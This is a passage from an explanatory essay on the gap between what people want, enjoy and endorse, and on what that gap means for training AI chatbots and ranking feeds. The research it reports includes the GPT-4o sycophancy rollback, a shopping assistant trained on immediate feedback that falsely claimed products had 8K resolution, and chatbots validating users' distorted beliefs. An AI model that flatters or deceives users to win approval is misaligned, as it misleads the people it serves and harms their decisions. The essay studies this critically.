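The sum also depends on what the person does after putting the phone away. In the table, the rest of the hour counts as neutral. If they would read a novel instead, at +1, the totals for the hour become 7, 14 and 11. If the novel is worth +3, the totals become 7, 20 and 21, and C's is higher than B's. A program that has data on people only while they use the feed can't make this comparison.

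Designers already have to decide when to take a reading. The simulated user in *RLVER* is a language model that updates an emotion score, on a scale of 0 to 100, after every reply. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100. A user who is miserable for eight turns and delighted on the ninth therefore gives the system the same reward as one who is delighted throughout. Training raised the model's score on a test with simulated users from 13.3 to 79.2. For the three evenings, this method would compare only the last scores, −2, +1 and +6, and would rank C highest.

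*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that instead scores the simulated user's emotion after each reply, with +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. The system compares this emotion with those that other possible replies would have caused, and gives later turns less weight. Adding up the scores without the comparison or weighting would give evening A 0, B 3 and C 1. This sum is closer to total utility, but it treats mild pleasure and delight as equal.

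### Aims without a feeling

Knowing how someone feels doesn't reveal what they are trying to do, because many aims have no characteristic feeling. People may be bored while filling in a tax return, learning irregular verbs, or sitting through a school concert to hear their daughter play for two minutes. A program that acted only on their boredom would interrupt all three activities.

People may also want something they know will feel bad. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether a mole on her arm looks dangerous. The truthful answer will frighten her, and vague reassurance will cheer her up. A system rewarded for her mood over the next minute would learn to reassure her, even though she asked because she wanted to know.

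Wang and colleagues report that their training moved the model away from offering solutions and towards showing empathy. That helps a user who wants comfort, but not one who wants to know how to restart a boiler. They partly avoid this problem by giving each simulated user a goal and a hidden intention, which help determine how the user's emotion changes. But the designers supply those aims, whereas an AI that reads a real person's face isn't told what that person's goals are.

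Brain signals may help when they reflect a judgement instead of pleasure. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) tries to estimate from a person's brain signals how well an artificial agent is performing. Someone who sees a robot heading for a vase may register a mistake without feeling much. That signal would carry some information about the person's aims, because recognising a mistake requires an idea of what the robot should be doing. But it would not show whether the person cares about the vase or the carpet under it.

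### Pleasure that people don't feel

Facial reactions in rats and infants are evidence of "liking", which need not be conscious. If the same is true of adults, a program that reads their faces might detect a pleasure reaction in someone who feels no pleasure. Berridge (2003) argues in *Pleasures of the brain* that people lack direct access to these basic reactions and have to interpret them, so they can fail to report some reactions and perhaps report others that did not occur.

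The best-known evidence in healthy adults comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005), in which thirsty people drank less after angry faces they hadn't noticed. In the first of its two experiments, each face flashed up for 16 milliseconds while 39 students did another task. Very thirsty students then poured an estimated 79 ml of a lemon-lime drink and drank 46 ml after happy faces, compared with an estimated 37 ml poured and 12 ml drunk after angry ones. Their mood ratings stayed the same, even when they rated their mood immediately after the faces.

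In the second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of a drink. Very thirsty students who rated it immediately would pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. They also wanted to drink more after happy faces, but they didn't rate the drink as more delicious. The faces changed how much people pursued the drink, so the cause could be unfelt "wanting" as easily as unfelt "liking".

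The students may also have faintly seen the expressions. Winkielman and colleagues tested for this by asking them to pick out the flashed face from a pair, and the students did no better than chance. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues, 2012) points out that both faces in each pair had the same expression. The test therefore couldn't show whether the students could tell happy from angry, and people in an earlier study could do so under similar conditions. Shevrin and Panksepp worked together because Shevrin thinks emotions can be unconscious and Panksepp thinks they can't. In their own experiments, they flashed pleasant and unpleasant words too briefly for anyone to detect. Switching between the two changed how powerful people felt but not how pleasant they felt, which didn't settle the disagreement.

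In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) again found that faces affected drinking without a change in mood. They acknowledge that larger samples would be needed to show that mood stays the same.

If unfelt "liking" does occur, designers have to decide whether to count it. A program trained to read faces using people's reports of their feelings would leave it out, and might then fail to explain why someone poured a second glass of a drink. A program trained on the facial reactions themselves would include it, and would overestimate how good the drink felt.

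### Combining affect with behaviour

A program that has both kinds of evidence can look for cases where they disagree. Suppose Anna opens a feed more often each month but enjoys it less each time. Her visits alone would suggest that she likes it more and more, while her face would suggest that she is losing interest. Together, the two trends suggest that something other than enjoyment is bringing her back.

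A rule that flagged only falling pleasure would miss people like the drinkers in the ten-year study, whose liking for alcohol stayed high. To catch them, the program would have to flag any activity that someone spends more time on without a matching increase in pleasure. That would produce many more false alarms, such as when someone takes a new job with a longer commute.

The opposite pattern could be useful too. Someone who is visibly happy whenever she sees her friends but rarely arranges to meet them may be underestimating how much she will enjoy it, or her friends may live too far away to meet often.

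Readings from before, during and after an experience could also help explain a disappointing choice, such as when someone keeps ordering a dessert they don't much enjoy.

- If she talks about it fondly the next day, she may be misremembering it.
- If she is unenthusiastic the next day but excited again when the trolley comes past, "wanting" is more likely. A mistaken prediction should fade as she gains experience.
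- If she shows no excitement even beforehand, she may be ordering it out of habit.

But people can have good reasons for behaving in ways that fit these patterns. For someone who buys a lottery ticket every week, a few days of pleasant daydreaming may be worth the price, even though their excitement before the draw and disappointment after it look like "wanting" or repeated misprediction. Researchers quoted by the Association for Psychological Science make a similar point about holidays, which people may choose partly because the anticipation and the memories last longer than the trip.

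Hard training would probably also cause a false alarm. Someone preparing for a marathon runs more each week and may feel worse on each run. Readings taken afterwards could help, because she may be proud of what she has done. Wirtz and colleagues cite a study of cyclists on a three-week tour of California, who complained during the trip about rain, exhaustion and irritating companions but remembered it much more fondly. However, a good memory of an activity doesn't prove that it was worthwhile.

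Grief is harder still, because the person may not feel better at any stage. A widower might look through photographs of his wife more often as the anniversary of her death approaches, and cry more each time. A program that flagged anything a person sought more often but enjoyed less might hide the photographs. The system that compares possible replies would avoid this mistake if he were equally sad whatever it said, since no reply would score higher than another. But if a joke about football would cheer him up for a minute, the system would learn to change the subject.

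## How far do wanting and liking diverge when people use AI systems and feeds?

A real trial of chatbots closely resembles the imaginary case of Anna, who opened her feed more often each month while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who talk to a friendly AI every weekday come to want it more and like it less, as some people do with drugs.

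### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. To make these versions, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote, and multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive multiples made the model joke, claim feelings and take a personal interest in the user, and negative multiples did the opposite. Written instructions would have been less reliable because a participant could have undone them by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

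Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made no difference to how much participants liked the chatbot.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. Every Friday they also used a 0 to 100 scale to rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues treat the ratings of engagingness and likeability as measures of liking, and sadness at parting as a measure of wanting.

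| Measure | Lead of the two warm versions over the two cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 11 points in the first session, 4 in the twentieth | Fell for warm versions, rose for cold ones |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 points (not significant) | Lead stayed about the same |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 points on average | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points on average | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |

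Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the warm versions lost about 3 points and the cold ones gained nearly 4. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, but the gap had narrowed. Slightly more than half of that narrowing came from participants growing to like the cold versions, and the rest from their tiring of the warm ones.

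The version with a warmth multiplier of 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the full-strength version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their version with a multiplier of 0.28.

The month of conversations didn't improve people's psychosocial health. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being before and after the trial. The warm and cold groups ended with the same emotional health, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health didn't differ significantly either. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

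People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people in a separate study who had one conversation and then none for a month. They may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The comparison between studies is weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two.

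### Did people want the chatbot more and like it less?

Averages could hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated a trend in each for every participant and sorted people by whether the trends rose or fell:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. That is a strong description for a group sorted only by the direction of each trend, since it could include people whose ratings barely changed. The table also shows that wanting and liking usually moved together. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people would show both, more than the 23.0% who did.

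The comparison between warm and cold versions is better evidence that warmth matters. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. Warmth seems to increase the risk, but most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, with one extra case for every 11 people.

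Sadness at parting is also a poor measure of "wanting" in Berridge's sense, which shows in what people pursue. The trial set the number of conversations in advance, so participants couldn't show wanting by coming back more often. They may have been sad because they had enjoyed the conversations and expected to miss them, as people can be at the end of a holiday. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which fits this explanation well.

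Participants who had talked to warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 5.8 points. This is closer to wanting, but only in the ordinary, conscious sense. A single conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on this intention a month later, so the effect may require repeated contact.

The trial tested behaviour once, at the end, when participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned them nothing more. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). But the rate of goodbyes didn't differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions. It was highest with the moderately warm version and also fairly high with the coldest one. Some people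 may have said goodbye out of politeness. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but this again compares two studies, and people weren't randomly assigned between them.

Even real attachment can be harmless. Couples often become more attached as the excitement of a new relationship fades. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that partners in a healthy relationship also come to understand each other better, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

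Another long trial found the opposite. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot, designed to agree with them, and others with a neutral or challenging one. People felt slightly more understood over time by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The decline that Kirk and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers ask the question.

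### Paying people to use social media less

Researchers can measure how much people use feeds, which is better evidence of decision utility than a question about sadness. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital addiction* (2026). An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

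The experiment tested for two components of addiction as economists define it. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes a person use it more tomorrow. To measure it, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

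The other ingredient is a self-control problem: people plan to use something less but don't follow through. Some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with the limits taking effect the next day. 89% used it without being paid to, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to. Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have less effect.

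In an economic model fitted to these results, self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for an estimated 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

This is good evidence that people scroll more than they would choose to in advance. But it doesn't show that they dislike the extra 48 minutes, since people can enjoy something and still wish they had gone to bed. It also doesn't show that cue-driven "wanting" is the cause, because ordinary impatience could have the same effect.

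Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report in *Digital Addiction*, an earlier paper on the experiment, that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Such people could keep visiting a feed long after users in the engagement model of Kleinberg and colleagues would quit.

Cutting the extra use makes people feel slightly better, as we'd expect if that use felt bad. Payment improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The limit tool improved it by 0.04, which wasn't statistically significant. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

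Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give similar results. In two large experiments before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) had some users deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. Compared with the control group, those who stayed off for six weeks improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason magazine (2025) noted that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

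These effects are averages that include many people who may not have a problem. In the 2020 experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Elections are also an unusually stressful time to be on social media, so the benefit of leaving might be smaller in an ordinary month.

People also value these platforms highly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that each platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year, beyond anything they pay. These rough figures come from choices, so they measure decision utility rather than enjoyment. Even so, someone who wants to spend an hour less on Instagram may have good reasons to keep the account.

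### What engagement ranking shows people

The experiments with payments and limits concern how long people spend on a feed, while other research examines what the feed shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose with those that users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.

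The gap was even wider in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds. Feeds built from what participants said they wanted differed more from the engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did. A post's popularity therefore seems to have been a worse guide than chance to whether these users wanted to see it. The top of the engagement feed also gave less priority to trustworthy sources.

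Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but might show people more of what they already agree with. In the news study, by contrast, the feeds that participants put together showed them about as many opposing views as the engagement feed did, perhaps partly because 30% of the people interviewed were political independents.

Both studies show a gap between what people click on and what they say they want. Unpleasant feelings are only one possible reason for the gap, and neither study establishes that people enjoyed the engagement feed less. A user may find a furious argument gripping and still say they would rather not see it.

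### Training on ratings of single replies

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which look more like reports of liking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

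In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change looked beneficial on its own, so the episode doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

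The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because these users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

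Early feedback can be misleading. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points in engagingness after one conversation, nearly three times their lead after four weeks. But a developer would choose the warm versions at either point, so collecting the same rating later wouldn't change the choice. Asking about helpfulness would, because the warm versions had no real advantage there.

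Ratings of a chatbot's advice can also be wrong when users give them straight away, because they then depend partly on how well users expect things to turn out, which is predicted utility. The chatbot can raise that expectation by giving better advice or by making the advice sound better than it is, and training on the ratings rewards both.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small model as a shopping assistant. They trained one on feedback that a simulated customer gave before learning how a purchase had turned out, and the other on feedback given after the customer had seen the outcome. In their examples, a model trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, while a model trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

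They then tried both versions on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
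| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, so a company that relied on them would have no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The later ratings differ greatly. The customers chose what they expected to be happy with, so this is clearly misprediction rather than "wanting". It is also easy to correct, because the product either met the requirement or didn't, and the customer found out within minutes.

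### When people change their minds about a conversation

In ordinary use, the consequences of a conversation may take days to appear, and researchers have only begun to track them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations when they happened and again after a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in eight. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The sample is tiny, and the fall in trust barely reached statistical significance, so the study mainly shows that collecting delayed ratings is feasible.

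Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had far more data but could look at only one conversation at a time. They used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

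In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these people regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me".

Conversations in which users had acted against their own values often contained expressions of regret, and they received a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So these findings don't show that people praised the same conversations they later regretted. Users often rated risky conversations favorably before anything had gone wrong. The data would miss anyone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude.

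Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training in place of a human rater. They gave it sets of replies to 360 prompts they had designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over users' judgements. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not greatly change the share that took over those judgements. This suggests that training on human preferences doesn't always push a chatbot towards such behaviour, though in this case it did little to prevent it.

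People can also keep liking a chatbot that makes other parts of their lives less satisfying. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better afterwards than those given the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. If it is real, ratings of the chatbot would not reflect it, even if the developer collected them much later, because the loss occurs in conversations with friends and family.

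In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Choosing the sycophantic chatbot reveals a preference for a pleasant conversation, which may be reasonable for someone who wants comfort after a bad day.

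In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot personalised from a survey or from memory did not regret what they had shared and decided any more than people who used an ordinary one. All the groups came to see their chatbot as more competent over time. The study compared levels of personalisation and did not test flattery, so it doesn't contradict the findings on sycophancy, but it is evidence against the idea that personalising a chatbot generally leads to regret.

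People can also underestimate how much they will like talking to an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people shared an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger, and didn't always get the partner they had chosen. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. The AI gave better support than a human only to people who had chosen it, but talking to an AI made people more inclined to choose one next time, even if they had first wanted a human. Someone who saw only the growing use might suspect dependence, even though some of these people had found that they liked talking to an AI more than they expected.

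Developers could ask users for a second rating a few days after a conversation, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues did. This would catch a bad purchase or an email that caused an argument, but it would work less well for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude had validated. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of the 50 or so users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, and such conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

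## Which of these should count as what a person wants?

Experiments can show that a person's choices, feelings and considered opinions conflict, but they can't settle which of these an AI, a doctor or a government should go by, because that depends on values. Philosophers and economists have given four main answers: what the person enjoys, what they choose, what they endorse on reflection, or a combination in which none of these is decisive alone.

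- Tom has stopped drinking and sincerely wants to stay sober. He correctly expects that a bottle of vodka would bring him a little pleasure and a lot of trouble. He walks past his old pub and relapses.
- Leo took part in the cold-water experiment. He chose to repeat the longer trial, which contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, because he remembered it as less bad.
- Clara has climbed a high mountain. She was cold, sick and frightened for nearly all of ten days and overjoyed for an hour at the top. She would do it again.

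### Enjoyment

For Bentham, only pleasure and pain matter in the end, so the best outcome for each of these people is the one that feels best overall. Kahneman and his co-authors are more cautious and apply experienced utility only where a separate value judgement makes it relevant.

Leo's case suits this answer well, because only his comfort was at stake and he chose more pain for no benefit. Kahneman's interest in experienced utility began with a similar puzzle, which he describes in *A conversation with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), an interview with the Oxford economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve. Suppose people need a painful injection every day and never get used to it. They wouldn't pay the same to go from 20 injections to 15 as to go from 10 to 5, although either change saves them five equally painful injections.

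Errors like these matter for policy because governments often value things by asking people what they would pay for them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore using measured experience instead. They point out that unforeseen adaptation and the focusing illusion distort people's predictions, so what people say they would pay can be a poor guide to how a policy would make them feel.

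A hedonist, someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would probably also tell Tom not to drink, but only because of the misery that would follow. If vodka caused no hangover and had no other bad effects, the hedonist would have no objection, however much Tom wanted to be sober. His wish would count only to the extent that going against it made him feel bad.

Clara is the hardest case of the three. Suppose she was awake for 16 hours a day and felt −3 for all of them except the hour at the summit, when she felt +9. The total is 159 × (−3) + 9, or −468, so the climb looks like a serious mistake. A hedonist can reply that the sum should include how she felt afterwards. If pride in the climb lifts her mood by just 0.1 of a point, it will make up the loss in 4,680 waking hours, or less than ten months. This is a fair reply, but it makes the value of the climb depend on her mood in the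 following year. Clara might say she would have gone even if she had expected to forget it.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they chose. Clara could float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, convinced that she was standing on the summit, without feeling the cold or fear. Nozick thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in the machine because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

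A comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, makes a similar point in reply to a post by lukeprog on the neuroscience of desire. The post equated winning at life with satisfying one's desires, and the commenter warns against confusing this with feeling satisfied. A mother who wants her sick daughter to recover doesn't get what she wants from a pill that makes her believe the girl is well. An AI that maximised "liking" would prefer a cure to the pill only if the cure produced more pleasure.

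Hedonists have two main replies. First, refusing the machine is a choice, and choices are often poor guides to how things will feel. Someone who imagines the tank thinks about the wires and the people left behind, much as the students who imagined California thought about its weather. Second, people may prefer whatever life they are used to. If you learned that you had been in such a machine since birth, and that your real life was an unfamiliar one outside it, you might well hesitate to leave.

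The other reply is that people can want things that do them no good. A hedonist can accept that the mother wants her daughter to recover and still insist that only the mother's feelings affect how well the mother's life goes. This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that enjoyment is what people want. An AI built on it would serve people's welfare as hedonists understand it, sometimes against their wishes.

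### Would people choose what makes them happier?

Few people will ever have to decide about an experience machine, so it is useful to study more ordinary choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6 hours of sleep. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

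The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually in the same direction, as these results from the students show:

| Choice | Expected to be happier with the first, would choose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A sociable college or a highly selective one | 22% | 3% |
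| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

(The percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

Random slips would have produced about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other, as they did with the fruit. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch between their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. Their expectations about having a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happy family or social status helped to explain what they would choose. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding 11 other aspects of life raised this only to 41%.

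The 83% probably overstates how many people care only about happiness. Someone who also cares about other things may still choose the happier option if the alternative doesn't offer enough of them. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by asking some of the Denver patients to choose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three different incomes. At any one income, an average of 12% chose the option they expected to make them less happy, but 22% did so at least once. A fifth of the students also admitted trying to make their answers consistent.

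These choices were imaginary, but the same team later studied real ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, they surveyed students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The rankings matched the students' expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70–80% of the time. Some students prioritized prestige, or where their spouse wanted to live. They had prepared for this decision for years, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the mismatches.

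A hedonist can still call these choices mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to factors that seem like rational reasons to choose something, such as the size of a salary. The surveys can't rule this out, because they compare choices with predicted utility, not with how the students later felt. But they do show that people knowingly give up some expected happiness for other things.

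Kahneman came to a similar conclusion about his own work. He had once believed that experience was what mattered and that life satisfaction was a biased judgement of it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he says he left happiness research partly because people don't seem to want to maximise experience, but to be satisfied with themselves and their lives. In the interview with De Neve, he says that people want "a good story for their life" and make long-term decisions by anticipating their memories.

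This describes Clara well, but it is less clear how many people are like her. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, told Kahneman after the interview that he had asked a few hundred students there whether they would rather be satisfied with their lives or feel happy from day to day. About 60% chose satisfaction and 40% chose day-to-day happiness. Dolan also doubted that what motivates people is a good standard, because they so often mispredict what their goals will bring them. Kahneman answered that he was talking about long-term decisions and didn't know what maximising experience over the long term would mean. He had not adopted life satisfaction as the right measure either. He said the problem had left him "totally puzzled and baffled", so he moved on to other things.

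### Choice

Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, thinks economists should stop trying to work out what people really want. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, Sugden (2018) tells a story in which he reads a forecast of sun on Friday and plans to spend Saturday weeding and cleaning the patio. On Saturday he sees the sunshine, goes to the beach instead and orders crab sandwiches at a café. The café's owner had also read the forecast, expected people to come on impulse and bought extra crab.

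Many behavioural economists would say this person has two selves, a far-sighted "Planner" who wanted a tidy patio and an impulsive "Doer" who wanted the beach. They usually side with the Planner. Sugden sees no reason to think that Friday's preference was more truly his than Saturday's, and he thinks it is a virtue of markets that they serve the preferences people have when they buy.

A model he built with Ben McQuillin illustrates this. Each person has one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, to use over two periods. In the first period they give wine a weight of 0.25 and money 0.75, and they plan as if these weights will never change. In the second period the weights are reversed. Without traders, people consume half a unit of each good in each period, and the price of wine rises from a third of a unit of money to three units.

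A trader who foresees this can profit by buying wine early and selling it later. If competition between traders brings the price to 1 in both periods, people consume 0.75 of money and 0.25 of wine in the first period, then 0.25 of money and 0.75 of wine in the second. The model measures how good each period is by adding up the logarithms of the amounts, multiplied by their weights:

| | Without traders | With traders |
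|---|---|---|
| First period, by the preferences people have then | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Second period, by the preferences people have then | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Average of both periods, by first-period preferences | −0.69 | −0.84 |

The traders make people better off in each period according to their preferences at the time, but worse off according to the plan those people made at the start. Whether the traders have helped depends on whether the plan has special authority, and Sugden thinks it doesn't.

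Sugden doesn't claim that choices reveal what is good for people. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he gives the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. A bigger pension is better for her whether she spends it on a cruise, on care in old age or on a home for stray dogs, so a financial adviser can recommend it without judging what should matter in her life. Sugden thinks public officials should likewise give people more opportunities and let them decide how to use them.

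On this view Clara should climb and Leo should have his longer trial. Tom is a harder case, because a shopkeeper who stocked vodka in expectation of his relapse would be doing exactly what the café owner did. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that what matters most is the kind of life people are able to have, and that some choices are obviously errors. Sugden replies that calling an error obvious doesn't define it. But he accepts that a person whose self-control fails may act against a preference he holds at that moment. That seems to be true of Tom, and it makes him very different from a man who has changed his mind about weeding.

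Another criticism is that having options isn't enough. *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to Sugden based on a psychological theory of motivation, calls his proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it draws too little on psychology. A drinker who feels that alcohol controls him, for example, gains little from a second off-licence on his street.

### Reflection

Perhaps what a person wants is what they would endorse after thinking it over, which for Tom is staying sober. Kleinberg and colleagues take this approach in their engagement model, which measures utility by the judgement of system 2, the user's far-sighted side. Informed-preference theories go further and use the preferences people would have if they also knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well.

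People readily report a difference between what they would do and what they would like to do. Benjamin and colleagues asked some participants both which option they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of cases. These participants weren't facing any temptation when they answered, so the gap could be larger among people who are.

This answer seems to get all three cases right. Tom stays sober. Leo would probably switch to the short trial if he saw records of both side by side. Clara already knows how miserable she was and still wants to go back.

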